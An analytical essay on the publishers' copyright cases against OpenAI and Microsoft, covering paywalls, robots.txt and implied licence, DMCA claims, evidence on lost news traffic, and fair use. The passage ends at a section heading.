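The issue matters most to the Times and the Daily News group, which sell digital subscriptions. Judge Stein notes in *Opinion & Order* (2025) that Ziff Davis does not typically use paywalls. Even at the Times, most readers do not pay. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) reports nearly 10.1 million subscribers in late 2023, while 50 million to 100 million people use its digital content each week. Someone who reads a Times article for free has therefore not necessarily avoided paying for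 it.

### How the text can reach a user

ChatGPT may have memorised the article in training. In one example from the complaint, it reproduces parts of the Times's 2012 review of Guy Fieri's restaurant. The review went viral, so the training data could have included copies and quotations from other websites. Memorised text therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI or anyone else got past a paywall to collect it. A log of such a reply would contain the passage, probably with no links or web search. OpenAI would have to defend both the training copy and the reply as fair use, whether or not the article was paywalled.

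Browse may also fetch the article from the publisher's website, which may send the full text, a preview or a request to subscribe. The user sees only the finished answer, so the visible conversation may not show how much Browse received. In the complaint, ChatGPT with Browse reproduces the first two paragraphs of a May 2023 article about the Hamptons. A preview could have contained those paragraphs, so a passage from deep inside the article would be stronger evidence that Browse received the full text. When Browse fetches an article, OpenAI's own system makes the copy, and the company needs fair use or a licence to excuse it.

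A chatbot can also get article text from Microsoft's search index. The Times lets search engines read its articles so that people can find them, and expects the search engines to send readers to its site. It alleges that Microsoft's chatbot used copies in the Bing index to produce a long quote from an October 2023 article on what Hamas knew about Israel's military. Nobody had to get past a paywall to do this. The Times objects that Microsoft used access granted for search to supply the article itself.

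Browse might instead find a copy on another site, such as a newspaper that licensed the story or a forum where someone posted it. A link to that site in the log could reveal this, but a search for "nytimes.com" might miss the chat. The Times cannot prevent this by blocking Browse from its own pages. OpenAI could still be liable for copying the text, because a copier can infringe copyright without knowing who owns the work. But if the other site had a licence and charged nothing, the reader could have read the story there for free.

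Finally, a subscriber may paste an article into ChatGPT and ask for a summary. This case is the easiest to recognise in a log, because the article appears in the prompt, but the least useful to the publishers, because the user already had the text. On 25 June 2026, the Times dropped its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft were liable for contributing to infringement by their users. It still accuses the companies of infringing directly through what their own systems copy and display.

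An expert also has to check that the text actually comes from the article. In another example from the complaint, someone asked Bing Chat for the sixth paragraph of a Times article about working at Amazon. The chatbot invented a paragraph, including quotes it attributed to Moira Forbes. A log of that exchange would look like a reader getting an article one paragraph at a time, although the reader received none of it.

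### What the publishers have shown in public

Very little log evidence about paywalls is public. No public filing seems to include a chat from the 20 million sample in which a user asks to get round a paywall, and PPC Land's detailed account of the publishers' 92-page brief mentions none. The "paywalled out" request for "Snow Fall" comes from the Times's complaint, which was filed about two years before OpenAI produced the logs and does not identify who typed the request. According to OpenAI, the publishers claim they "might find examples" of users trying to get round the paywall. The public record does not show whether they found any, and some of those users may have deleted their chats.

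The redacted text may include a partial count, if OpenAI kept "paywall" among its search terms when it compared deleted and retained chats. An expert would still need to read the matching chats, because a student writing about the newspaper business or a programmer building a subscription site would also use the word.

The publishers also point to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people outside OpenAI set up for a specific task and share with other users. According to PPC Land, the publishers' brief lists tools named "Bypass Paywall", "Remove Paywall", "NYTimesGPT", "News Summarizer Ace" and "Article Reader". The brief describes the last as summarising paywalled items when a user supplies a web address.

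These names are good evidence that some developers expected people to want a way round paywalls, and that OpenAI's platform carried tools advertised for that purpose. They are weak evidence that anyone got past a paywall, because a tool called "Bypass Paywall" might fetch the full article, summarise a free preview or make something up. PPC Land gives no figures for how many people used the tools or how often they worked. Users' conversations with the tools would be much more informative than the names, if the sample contains any and the records identify which tool the user chose.

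Other evidence concerns how paywalled articles entered the training data. OpenAI used the Common Crawl archive from GPT-3 onward. Some news sites send the full article to the visitor's browser along with code that checks for a subscription. PPC Land cites November 2025 reporting that Common Crawl captures paywalled articles because its scraper never runs that code. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, demanded that Common Crawl stop enabling unauthorised use of members' content.

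The Times says the Common Crawl dataset contains at least 16 million unique records of its content, including recipes and product reviews, and more than 66 million records in total. Those figures don't separate paywalled pages from free ones or measure what ChatGPT showed users. For a user to read a paywalled article from the dataset through ChatGPT, the model would have to memorise the article and reproduce it. The experts rarely found such reproduction in the logs.

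OpenAI built another training dataset, WebText, by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to. The Times's website was the fifth-largest source in it, with 333,160 entries. OpenAI cannot attribute those copies to Common Crawl's scraper. But a metered paywall lets visitors read some articles for free, so the number of entries does not show that OpenAI got past the paywall.

### The messages unsealed in September 2026

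Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft employees warned in internal messages, made public in mid-September 2026, that AI products could replace journalism. Those warnings concern competition with news sites. They don't show whether users read paywalled articles through ChatGPT, because a chatbot can compete with a newspaper without giving anyone a paywalled article.

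Press coverage has made the paywall evidence sound stronger than the published quotations support. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) links the word "eviscerates" to paywalls in its headline. But *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) attributes the word to Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant, who was commenting on a statement that OpenAI's products were "substitutive". On paywalls, Chapell said that if there were evidence of deliberate circumvention, it would create a more serious problem for OpenAI.

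Abu-Fadel writes that the filings raise questions about paywalled material, but quotes no internal message about it. To help prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, the publishers could use a message in which an employee proposed collecting subscriber-only articles, or noticed that Browse was opening them and let it continue, but not a general remark about replacing publishers.

More details may become public. PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026) reports that the group asked the court on 29 September to unseal the redacted parts of the Times's complaint and its exhibits. The publishers do not object, but Microsoft does. In the public version, several paragraphs about Microsoft's alleged contribution to OpenAI's infringement are blank.

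### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI says it did not bypass paywalls, according to PayAuthors' summary of the company's October opposition brief. The summary lists this denial among OpenAI's points about collecting training data. OpenAI also says in the brief that its Common Crawl data was subject to the archive's own robots.txt policy, and that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains.

The denial and the publishers' account of Common Crawl could both be true. If the archive's scraper saved a paywalled article and OpenAI later downloaded the archive, OpenAI could have trained on the article without visiting the newspaper's website. The blocklist is harder to assess because the summary doesn't include its date or the models it covered. A list of domains would also miss copies of a Times article on other websites.

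OpenAI has made a narrower claim, that its products are not designed to evade paywalls. Law360's *OpenAI Products Not Designed To Evade Paywalls, Judge Told* covers a hearing at which OpenAI and Microsoft sought to dismiss some of the publishers' claims. A product can show a user paywalled text even if nobody designed it to.

For Browse, OpenAI relies mainly on its promise to respect robots.txt. Browse identified itself as "ChatGPT-User", and PPC Land says a publisher could refuse it with two lines in that file. OpenAI added a second name for Browse, "OAI-SearchBot", in 2024. OpenAI's training data crawler, GPTBot, has a separate name, so a publisher could refuse training but allow Browse. OpenAI also published its bots' internet addresses so that websites could set up a "hard block", in which the server rejects the request.

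A robots.txt file covers which programs may visit a site, regardless of whether the reader has paid for access. If a publisher had not refused Browse in that file and its server sent the full article, OpenAI could follow the rules and still give a non-subscriber the contents.

Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's GPTBot scraped its websites despite instructions in their robots.txt files to stay out. Judge Stein had to assume this was true when he considered OpenAI's motion to dismiss, and he did not decide whether it was. The allegation concerns training, not Browse, but it weakens any general claim that OpenAI's crawlers honour robots.txt.

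OpenAI's other main answer is that more than 96% of the alleged Browse copies were only short extracts in Bing's search results. If those extracts were no longer than the ones anyone can see on a search page, they gave ChatGPT little that a paywall would have hidden. The paywall question then mainly concerns the remaining copies, less than 4%, for which Browse may have requested the page itself. OpenAI could calculate this split only if its records distinguish search results from page requests, so those records might identify which subscriber-only pages Browse tried to open. The publishers' server records could help show what Browse received.

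The figure also complicates OpenAI's argument about blocking. Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, builds the index that supplies the extracts. A publisher that blocked ChatGPT-User would have stopped Browse from opening its pages, but Bing could still have sent the extracts. By OpenAI's numbers, blocking Browse could have prevented less than 4% of the alleged copies. To stop the rest at the source, a publisher might have had to block bingbot and risk losing readers who find it through Bing.

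### Whether failing to block Browse amounts to permission

OpenAI relies on two cases for its implied-licence defence. *De Forest Radio*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision, allows a court to infer a licence from an owner's conduct. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada court found that an author had impliedly licensed Google to keep copies of pages because the author knew how to opt out and did not.

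The Intercept blocked Browse in January 2024. The Times waited nearly a year after OpenAI's March 2023 announcement to refuse Browse in robots.txt, then added a hard block in April 2024. The public version of OpenAI's brief redacts most of the other publishers' dates. Many news organisations acted sooner. PPC Land reports that a Reuters Institute study of ten countries, which OpenAI cites, found that 48% of the most widely used news websites were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. This supports OpenAI's point that blocking was practical, but about half of the sites had not blocked the crawlers by then, and it would be a stretch to infer that all of those publishers had agreed to what Browse was doing.

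The publishers' full reply is under seal, but the complaint outlines the New York Times's position. The Times says it has never given anyone permission to use its articles for generative AI. Its web pages carry copyright notices and link to terms that restrict commercial use. It also contacted OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023 to raise concerns about intellectual property and discuss commercial terms. A company that knows the owner wants to negotiate a price has less reason to treat an unchanged text file as permission.

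OpenAI could answer that the Times was objecting to training and knowingly tolerated Browse. The complaint's account of the April talks does not separate the two. That answer becomes much weaker after 27 December 2023, when the Times sued over both. If "nearly a year" means February or March 2024, OpenAI is claiming an implied licence for a period when the Times was already suing it.

The closest precedent for the publishers is *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), from the same court. Meltwater ran a news-monitoring service that copied articles, and the court rejected its argument that it had a licence because robots.txt didn't block it. OpenAI says Meltwater offered no expert evidence about robots.txt, so the judge wrongly assumed that it could only permit or refuse all crawling. OpenAI's crawlers have separate names for separate uses, so it can argue that a publisher could choose which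 uses to allow.

That distinction is somewhat persuasive for pages that Browse requested directly. It is much less so for the Bing extracts, because a publisher that allowed bingbot was admitting a Microsoft search crawler, not ChatGPT-User. It does not help with copies on websites the publisher did not control. Even if a court accepts that a publisher allowed Browse to visit, it would still have to decide whether that permission covered giving users an article the publisher sold by subscription.

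### Getting past an access control under section 1201

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting a work or bypassing the measure without the owner's authority. A person can violate the section this way even if they copy little afterwards. This violation is separate from ordinary infringement and from the publishers' DMCA claim over removed copyright notices, which falls under section 1202.

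Ziff Davis based its section 1201 claim on robots.txt, not on a paywall, and Judge Stein dismissed it on 15 December 2025. He compared a robots.txt file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can open the page without a password or any other special step. He also held that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention, which requires something more like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

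Ziff Davis had cited *Healthcare Advocates* (2007), in which a Pennsylvania court treated a robots.txt file as an access control. Judge Stein distinguished that case because the file had actually prevented users from viewing archived pages through the Wayback Machine, an internet archive.

A paywall that withholds an article until a subscriber logs in is much more likely to qualify under that standard than a robots.txt file. A paywall that sends everyone the full text and hides it with code in the browser is a harder case. A publisher could argue that a scraper bypasses the code by not running it. OpenAI could reply, using Judge Stein's reasoning, that the scraper only read what the website had sent. For articles from Common Crawl, OpenAI could add that the archive's scraper, not OpenAI, visited the page.

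None of the news plaintiffs appears to have a section 1201 claim now. The Times's June 2026 complaint brings its DMCA count under section 1202 and contains no section 1201 claim. In April 2025, the Southern District of New York (2025) also considered the DMCA claims of the Times, the Daily News group and CIR under section 1202, and OpenAI's September 2026 brief describes the five publishers' remaining DMCA claim the same way. A message or log showing that OpenAI got past a login barrier would therefore not establish a violation that any of them is currently suing over, unless the court let them add the claim.

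### What a request to avoid paying could prove

A user's attempt to avoid a paywall can still be evidence of market harm. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the text of a particular subscriber-only article, rather than for a fact such as who won an election, wants the newspaper's own writing and knows that it costs money. If ChatGPT supplies much of that writing, the publisher has a good example of a copy replacing the original.

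The user's words alone do not prove a lost sale, because many people who meet a paywall leave without subscribing, and some would have found the story in another newspaper. An expert would need other evidence, such as subscription records or a survey, to estimate how many would have subscribed. The publishers could also argue that the current number matters less than what would happen if the practice became common, because courts consider widespread copying of the same kind under the fourth fair use factor.

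ChatGPT's reply matters as much as the user's request. If ChatGPT provides several paragraphs in the reporter's words, the chat supports the publishers' case. If it provides a few facts from a free search result, the user may have avoided the paywall without receiving anything that copyright protects. If it refuses, the chat is better evidence that OpenAI's safeguards work than that the publishers lost anything.

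## Whether ChatGPT takes readers away from news sites

ChatGPT takes a reader from a publisher when someone gets an answer from it and would otherwise have visited the publisher's website. No record can show whether that person would have made the visit. The log of the Hurricane Helene chat, for example, contains a question about landfall and ChatGPT's reply. Without ChatGPT, that user might have opened The New York Times, checked the National Hurricane Center, turned on the television or not looked for the answer at all.

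Both sides have therefore turned to other evidence and hired economists, according to PPC Land. OpenAI relies on the publishers' growth and a study of individual users that found no effect on visits. The publishers rely on Microsoft's click data, figures comparing how many pages AI companies collect with how many readers they send back, and statements by OpenAI and Microsoft executives.

### What would prove a lost visit

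The size of the loss depends heavily on how many people would have visited the publisher without ChatGPT. Suppose people held a billion conversations with ChatGPT, and 2% of them, or 20 million, were about the news. If 5% of those conversations replaced a visit to the Times, the Times lost a million visits. If links in ChatGPT's answers brought it 200,000 visits, its net loss was 800,000. But if only 1% replaced a visit, the links made up for all 200,000 lost visits.

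The logs can supply the 2% in this example and show how fully ChatGPT answered. Someone who asks when a storm will arrive needs one sentence, while someone who asks why the forecasts were wrong may still want to read an article. An expert could have people rate a few thousand answers by whether the user would need to look further.

The logs are little help with the 5%. Users occasionally give a clue, such as by pasting in a Times headline, but most people who ask about a storm or an election don't mention where they usually get their news.

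The logs record the links that ChatGPT offered but not whether users clicked them, though the publishers' own server records can count some of the people who arrive that way. Links from AI search tools can also fail to take readers to the publisher that paid for the reporting. For Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, researchers tested how tools including ChatGPT Search and Microsoft's Copilot cited 20 news publishers. The tools invented some links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles.

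The Daily News group's *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) describes Copilot returning the entire text of a Chicago Tribune article on 22 March 2024, a day after the newspaper put it online. The answer had no prominent link to the Tribune's site, and a reader who already had the full text had almost no reason to click through. Someone working for the publisher presumably typed the prompt, so the example shows what Copilot could do but not what its users were asking for.

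### How many people ask ChatGPT about the news

The publishers' figure of 14% to 24% comes from the study by Chatterji and colleagues, which OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) also cites. In the study, requests for information rose from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. This category is much broader than news, and the study gives no separate share for news, so the category's share is only a rough upper limit on how much of ChatGPT's use is news reading.

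The sample of 20 million logs ends in November 2024 and misses most of that year's growth, so a count of its news questions probably underestimates how often people ask ChatGPT about news today.

More people also use ChatGPT now. OpenAI told the court in September 2026 that over a billion people use its models. If 1% of them asked a model one question a week instead of visiting a news site, news sites would lose 10 million visits a week. Thousands of publishers would share that loss, so the five suing OpenAI might hardly notice their part.

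Neither side's public brief gives the share of the 20 million conversations in which users ask about news. OpenAI quotes the publishers' experts as saying that ChatGPT "satisf[ies] user demand for information" and so replaces news content, but objects that the experts do not identify which content. That criticism is fair if the experts stopped there, since a reader who skips a visit to the BBC is no loss to the Times. A separate dispute is whether copyright law counts a lost visit as harm when ChatGPT supplied only a bare fact.

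OpenAI also argues that the articles in the case are too old for ChatGPT to compete with. More than 95% of the works the Times is suing over appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. OpenAI's lawyers say that even if people learned the facts in those articles from ChatGPT, they would want today's news just as much. This argument is persuasive if the claim is that ChatGPT replaces the particular articles it learned from, because few people visit the Times to read decades-old articles.

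That argument is less persuasive for Browse, which can open an article published an hour ago. In its October opposition, OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing Browse with pretraining, according to PayAuthors. On that view, Browse alone is responsible for any visit a news site loses to an answer about today's storm. The publishers could reply that Browse only fetches the pages, and that a model has to learn to write about the news before it can turn those pages into an answer.

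### Goldfarb's study of individual users

Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, analysed data on individual users to see whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites. He found no impact. This is the most relevant kind of evidence either side has described in public, because it is a direct attempt to measure how often people would have visited those sites without ChatGPT.

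Such a study usually follows the same people over time and compares those who start using ChatGPT with those who have not yet. Suppose new ChatGPT users' visits to the Times fall from ten a month to nine. If everyone else's visits fall by the same amount, the likely cause is a quieter month for news, and the estimated effect of ChatGPT is zero. If everyone else's visits stay at ten, the estimated effect is one lost visit a month.

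OpenAI's public brief does not state whether Goldfarb used this design, or give his data source, sample size, dates or margin of error. Without the margin of error, "no impact" could mean that he could rule out a loss of even 1%, or that visits varied so much from person to person that he would have missed a loss of 10%. A few people visit news sites daily and many hardly ever do, so a study needs a large number of people to detect a small change.

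People also choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who becomes more interested in politics before an election may start using it and read more newspapers in the same month, which would hide a real drop in reading caused by ChatGPT. The bias could also exaggerate the drop, if people turn to ChatGPT when they are tired of the news and would have read less anyway.

Another problem is that people who take up ChatGPT may not use it for news. A programmer who began using it for code in early 2023, before it could search the web, may have started asking it about current events only two years later. If Goldfarb's data mostly cover the early period, his result could be correct for those years but be weak evidence about readers in 2026.

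The publishers' experts have criticised Goldfarb's analysis, but OpenAI's brief does not describe their objections, and the publishers' full October response is under seal. OpenAI complains that they offer no measurements of their own. That would not make Goldfarb's study any stronger, but it would leave the publishers without a rival estimate if Judge Stein finds the study sound.

For CIR and The Intercept, Goldfarb had too little data on individual users, so he looked at the sites' traffic instead and again found no impact. This is weaker evidence, because a site's traffic also depends on its own big stories and on how often social networks and search engines show its links. CIR's 2024 merger also makes its traffic before and after hard to compare.

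OpenAI wanted more evidence of how Google affected traffic to the Times. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2025) report that on 25 September 2025, the magistrate judge declined to extend the discovery period to include May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, its summaries above search results. Without that evidence, it would be harder for OpenAI to blame Google for any later fall in the Times's traffic, and harder for experts on either side to separate the two companies' effects.

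### The publishers' traffic, subscribers and revenue

OpenAI quotes the publishers' expert on traffic at the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis since ChatGPT's release, but redactions in each statement hide whether traffic rose or fell. Kint (2026), in *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it*, says OpenAI claims that traffic at the Times rose. Jason Kint runs Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include the Times.

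The Times's business has grown. OpenAI says the newspaper passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, up from nearly 10.1 million in late 2023, and is on pace for 15 million by the end of 2027. PPC Land reports that its digital advertising revenue was $114.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, 20.7% higher than a year earlier. Advertisers pay largely for readers' attention, so that increase makes a steep fall in readership unlikely, although higher ad prices could offset a modest fall.

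The Times could have lost subscribers to ChatGPT even as its total grew. If it would have had 12.3 million subscribers without ChatGPT, it lost 300,000 while setting a company record. The company also sells games, recipes and product reviews, so some of its growth may not reflect demand for news. Kint argues that fair use requires an analysis of each use of each work, and that looking at company-wide growth is the opposite of this. This is a good objection to treating revenue as proof that no harm occurred, but it doesn't make rising revenue evidence of harm.

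Ziff Davis is a better test because it depends on advertising and covers many of the topics people ask chatbots about, such as health and consumer electronics. OpenAI points out that Ziff Davis's revenue grew by 3.5% in 2025. Ziff Davis also did not consider generative AI a material threat to its business as of the 2024 financial year, and did not list it as a material risk in its 2025 annual report. These statements carry some weight because a listed company can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

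In August 2026, however, Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as its advertising revenue fell. PPC Land does not report that the company blamed ChatGPT. Readers with questions about symptoms may be turning to chatbots, but they may also be reading Google's summary at the top of the search page.

Much less is public about the other publishers. OpenAI's brief compares The Intercept's member donations before and after ChatGPT's release and describes the Daily News group's digital subscriptions, but both results are redacted.

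### Fewer clicks from Copilot than from Bing

The publishers' best measurement comes from Microsoft, which compared click-through rates (the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click) in its traditional Bing search engine and in Copilot. Rates for the websites of the Times and the Daily News group were 83% to 93% lower in Copilot, according to Davies and Guaglione. At those rates, links that drew 100 clicks in Bing would draw between 7 and 17 from the same number of appearances in Copilot. The figures were blacked out in the publishers' original public brief.

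This is strong evidence that people who read a chatbot's answer rarely open its sources, because Microsoft had no reason to exaggerate the drop and the comparison uses real behaviour on its own products.

A lower click rate on Copilot than on Bing does not show how many visits the publishers lost, because the total number of clicks also depends on how often people use each product. If Copilot users asked ten times as many questions as they would have on Bing, a rate 90% lower would produce the same number of clicks. People may also ask each product different questions. Someone who types "new york times" into Bing usually wants the newspaper's home page and will click, while few people would ask a chatbot for that. Copilot may also show several links under one answer, which lowers the rate for each link even if the user opens one of them.

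The figures are also for Copilot, not ChatGPT. Both give written answers with links, so a low rate for ChatGPT would not be surprising, but the publishers would need OpenAI's records to prove it.

Microsoft has also described this effect in its marketing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2026) reproduces a slide from a company webinar that reads, "AI summarizes results, reducing clicks and website visits." The product marketing manager who presented the slide did not dwell on it. The slide supports the claim that AI reduces visits but gives no figure for the size of the reduction.

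### Pages collected for each visitor sent back

The publishers also cite figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites and sells tools for controlling crawlers. According to those figures, Google collected two pages from websites for every visitor it sent them in 2015. By June 2025, the ratio was 18 to 1 for Google and 1,500 to 1 for OpenAI. Cloudflare's published data showed a lower ratio for OpenAI in mid-2025, 1,091 to 1. A Cloudflare dashboard opened in July 2026 showed ratios ranging from 118 to nearly 50,000, PPC Land reports.

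These ratios support the publishers' complaint that AI companies take much more from websites than they give back, but they are poor evidence of lost readers. If OpenAI's crawlers collected every page twice as often, the ratio would double even if readers' habits stayed the same. The page count may also include pages crawled for training rather than to answer someone's question. When someone taps a link in a phone app, the website may have no record of which app they came from, so Cloudflare may miss some visitors from ChatGPT.

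A falling ratio would not prove that ChatGPT takes no readers from news sites either. ChatGPT could send these sites twice as many visitors as before while answering ten times as many of the questions that people used to take to them.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft executives said

A less redacted version of the publishers' memorandum includes internal messages unsealed in September 2026, as well as testimony. Davies and Guaglione quote the best-known statement, in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products. Turley called the products "largely substitutive, period" and expected them to become more so as they improved.

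Katz quotes the same phrases but writes that the threat came from "artificial intelligence products". A manager who calls OpenAI's own products substitutes for publishers' work makes a concession about the defendant, but the same words about AI in general could be a forecast about the industry. The publishers' lawyers chose the quoted fragments, and the reports do not give the message's date or the surrounding sentences.

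Turley was in a good position to know how people used ChatGPT, but neither report quotes any data from the message. If it was based on internal data about users abandoning news sites, it would be among the most damaging documents in the case. If it was an opinion offered in a debate about strategy, it shows what a senior manager expected. "Substitutive" could also mean that people would get facts from ChatGPT instead of a newspaper, or that they would get the newspaper's own writing from ChatGPT, and only the second is clearly a copyright problem.

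Testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also suggests that chatbots take readers away from news sites. Davies and Guaglione quote him as saying that conversing with chatbots "has substituted ... giving you the information right there" on the AI platform "versus needing to go to the underlying source." Without the omitted words, it is hard to tell how broad a concession this was. The statement is consistent with the Copilot click data, but few people would dispute it as a description of how chatbots work.

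Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that its models were "excellent at news". A Microsoft executive warned of a "doom loop" that would hurt both the company's models and the web, presumably because publishers with fewer readers would produce less for the models to learn from. According to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), the publishers also quote Microsoft's lead lawyer, who said that chatbots, unlike a list of links, are "actually designed to answer your question".

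Outside lawyers disagree about how much this evidence will matter. Abu-Fadel reports that one considered it damaging but not decisive. It should help the publishers show that the companies foresaw the harm, but it cannot establish what share of its visits the Times lost, if any. OpenAI will answer Turley's prediction with Goldfarb's data.

### Independent research on chatbots and news traffic

*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) studied how publishers' traffic changed when they blocked AI crawlers. The researchers used a web archive to find the month each publisher's robots.txt file first refused OpenAI's crawlers. They compared traffic before and after each block with traffic at publishers that had not yet blocked the crawlers. Monthly visits fell by 23.1% after blocking and stayed lower.

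PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired* reports that larger publishers also lost visits in data from Comscore, which tracks a panel of internet users, while mid-sized publishers gained them.

Large publishers seemed to do better when they let AI companies in, but this helps OpenAI less than it first appears to. The study measures what one publisher loses by withdrawing, not what all publishers lose because ChatGPT exists. If the Chicago Tribune blocks OpenAI, ChatGPT can still answer a question about Chicago from another newspaper's report, so the Tribune loses the link as well as the reader. Every publisher could therefore be worse off because of ChatGPT and still lose more by blocking it.

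It is also hard to see how losing visitors from ChatGPT could reduce a publisher's traffic by nearly a quarter. About 80% of the top publishers in the study blocked the crawlers in 2023, when ChatGPT was probably sending news sites very few visitors. Publishers that blocked early may have differed from the rest in some other way that lowered their traffic later.

### Google's AI summaries

Most of the other research concerns Google, and its findings may not hold for ChatGPT. *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, a blog post by Scrunch, which sells AI marketing tools, notes that Google puts its AI Overview into a search the reader was already making, directly above links to publishers, whereas ChatGPT is a separate place that people choose to go before, after or instead of a search.

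The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 70,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one, UCLA Anderson Review reports. They ended the session after 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without. According to Scrunch, about 20% of news searches led to a publisher when Google showed a summary, compared with about 30% when it did not.

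Neither comparison proves that the summaries caused the whole difference. Google decides when to show one, and may do so more often for simple questions, where people would have clicked on fewer results anyway. A randomised study avoids this problem by choosing at random who sees the summaries. PPC Land reports that one such study found the summaries cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. That is close to what the non-randomised comparisons suggested.

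Publishers report smaller losses in their overall search traffic. In May and June 2025, Digital Content Next asked 19 of its member companies about visitors from Google, and most had lost between 1% and 25% of them, according to Digiday. Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites an estimate by the data firm Similarweb that search traffic worldwide fell 15% in a year. These figures have no comparison group, so the losses may reflect both readers who left for ChatGPT and others who read less news.

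The research on Google helps the publishers because it shows that a written answer can keep people from clicking on its sources. It also helps OpenAI, which can argue that Google caused any recent decline in visits to news sites, since Google sends them far more readers than ChatGPT does. To measure ChatGPT's effect in the same way, researchers would have to randomly give some people access to its web search, withhold it from others and count both groups' visits to news sites. Neither side describes such an experiment in its public brief.

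## How the log evidence bears on fair use

### What the motions ask Judge Stein to decide

The publishers want Judge Stein to rule before trial that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed their copyrights by training models on their articles, and that fair use does not excuse it. They seek rulings on grounding and chatbot replies against Microsoft only. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers consider those claims against OpenAI not ready for a ruling until the court decides the sanctions motion over the logs. If the court granted that motion in full, the publishers would no longer have to prove from the surviving chats that ChatGPT copied their articles.

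The publishers' motion therefore doesn't depend on finding an infringing reply among the 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The sample matters to the first ruling mainly because OpenAI relies on it. OpenAI has asked Judge Stein to hold that both pretraining and Browse are fair use, and the first evidence it offers is its expert's count of 24 copied passages. It has not asked him to rule that every reply is lawful, and it notes that a claim about a particular reply would need its own infringement analysis. Even if OpenAI won on both points, the publishers could still sue over replies that repeat or closely follow their articles.

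Microsoft wants judgment on all the claims the Times and the Daily News group brought against it. Its lawyers argue that training the model behind Copilot on books and news was fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

Judge Stein can grant summary judgment only if the sides do not genuinely dispute any fact that could change the result. The rate of word-for-word copying may be undisputed, since experts for both sides found similar numbers. But the sides disagree about whether the sample represents ordinary use and whether publishers lose readers to ChatGPT, so a trial may have to settle those questions if the ruling depends on them. If Stein bars OpenAI from using the sample, the company will have to rely on its expert's other tests, such as the one in which prompts about 710 random articles produced no copying.

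### Whether ChatGPT's replies affect the fairness of training

The logs have little bearing on the second fair use factor, the nature of the works, but they could affect the other three. How much they matter to the claim about training depends on whether a court considers only the training or also the output users see.

The US government wants courts to assess training separately from ChatGPT's replies. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated 1 September, the U.S. Department of Justice writes that training "does not reveal anything to the public at all". It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which requires courts to assess each use of a work separately. The department accepts that a reply may not be transformative if it reconstructs an article and passes it on, but says courts can judge such replies case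 by case. In its view, a "tiny sliver of anomalous reconstructive outputs" could not justify cutting off training or threatening it with massive liability.

Under this approach, training would be just as fair if the experts had found 24,000 copied passages instead of 24. The approach would protect OpenAI if the publishers discredited the sample, but it would also make the number OpenAI emphasises most almost irrelevant to the main claim.

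OpenAI separates training from output less strictly. Under the first factor, it argues that the publishers wrote articles for people to read, while OpenAI used them to find language patterns so that a model could write new text. It cites the low copying rates to rebut the publishers' claim that ChatGPT repeats articles extensively. Under the third factor, it argues that copying whole articles was reasonable because its models are designed not to display them. The same reasoning would have hurt OpenAI if the logs had shown millions of users receiving whole articles.

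The *Google Books* decision gives output evidence a larger role than the government does. The Second Circuit considered Google's search function, its short extracts and the libraries' copies separately. But when it asked whether Google had copied too much, it focused more on how much text the public could see than on how much Google had scanned. Judge Stein has to follow that decision, so he will probably consider ChatGPT's replies when he decides whether training was fair use, even if he treats them as secondary.

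The publishers argue that training and grounding serve the same purpose as their articles, delivering news to readers. PayAuthors reports that the publishers also use the Warhol decision to argue that the companies had no justification for copying the articles, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise. OpenAI could reply that a model trained on trillions of words can do without almost any single source, so a test of strict necessity would count against copying any of them.

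Sorting the logs by subject would help with the question of purpose but would not settle it. If only a small share of chats concerned the news, OpenAI could fairly describe ChatGPT as a general writing and research tool. The publishers could still argue that ChatGPT is a very large news service, because a billion people use it and even a small share of their questions is a large number.

OpenAI also cites the publishers' own use of its models as evidence that the models have public value, but this may carry little weight. In an earlier dispute over evidence, Judge Wang held that fair use requires scrutiny of the defendant's use of the works, and found that OpenAI and Microsoft had not shown why the Times's use of AI was relevant, according to SDNY Blog's *New York Times AI Use Not Relevant to Microsoft's Fair Use Defense*.

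### What other courts did with evidence about outputs

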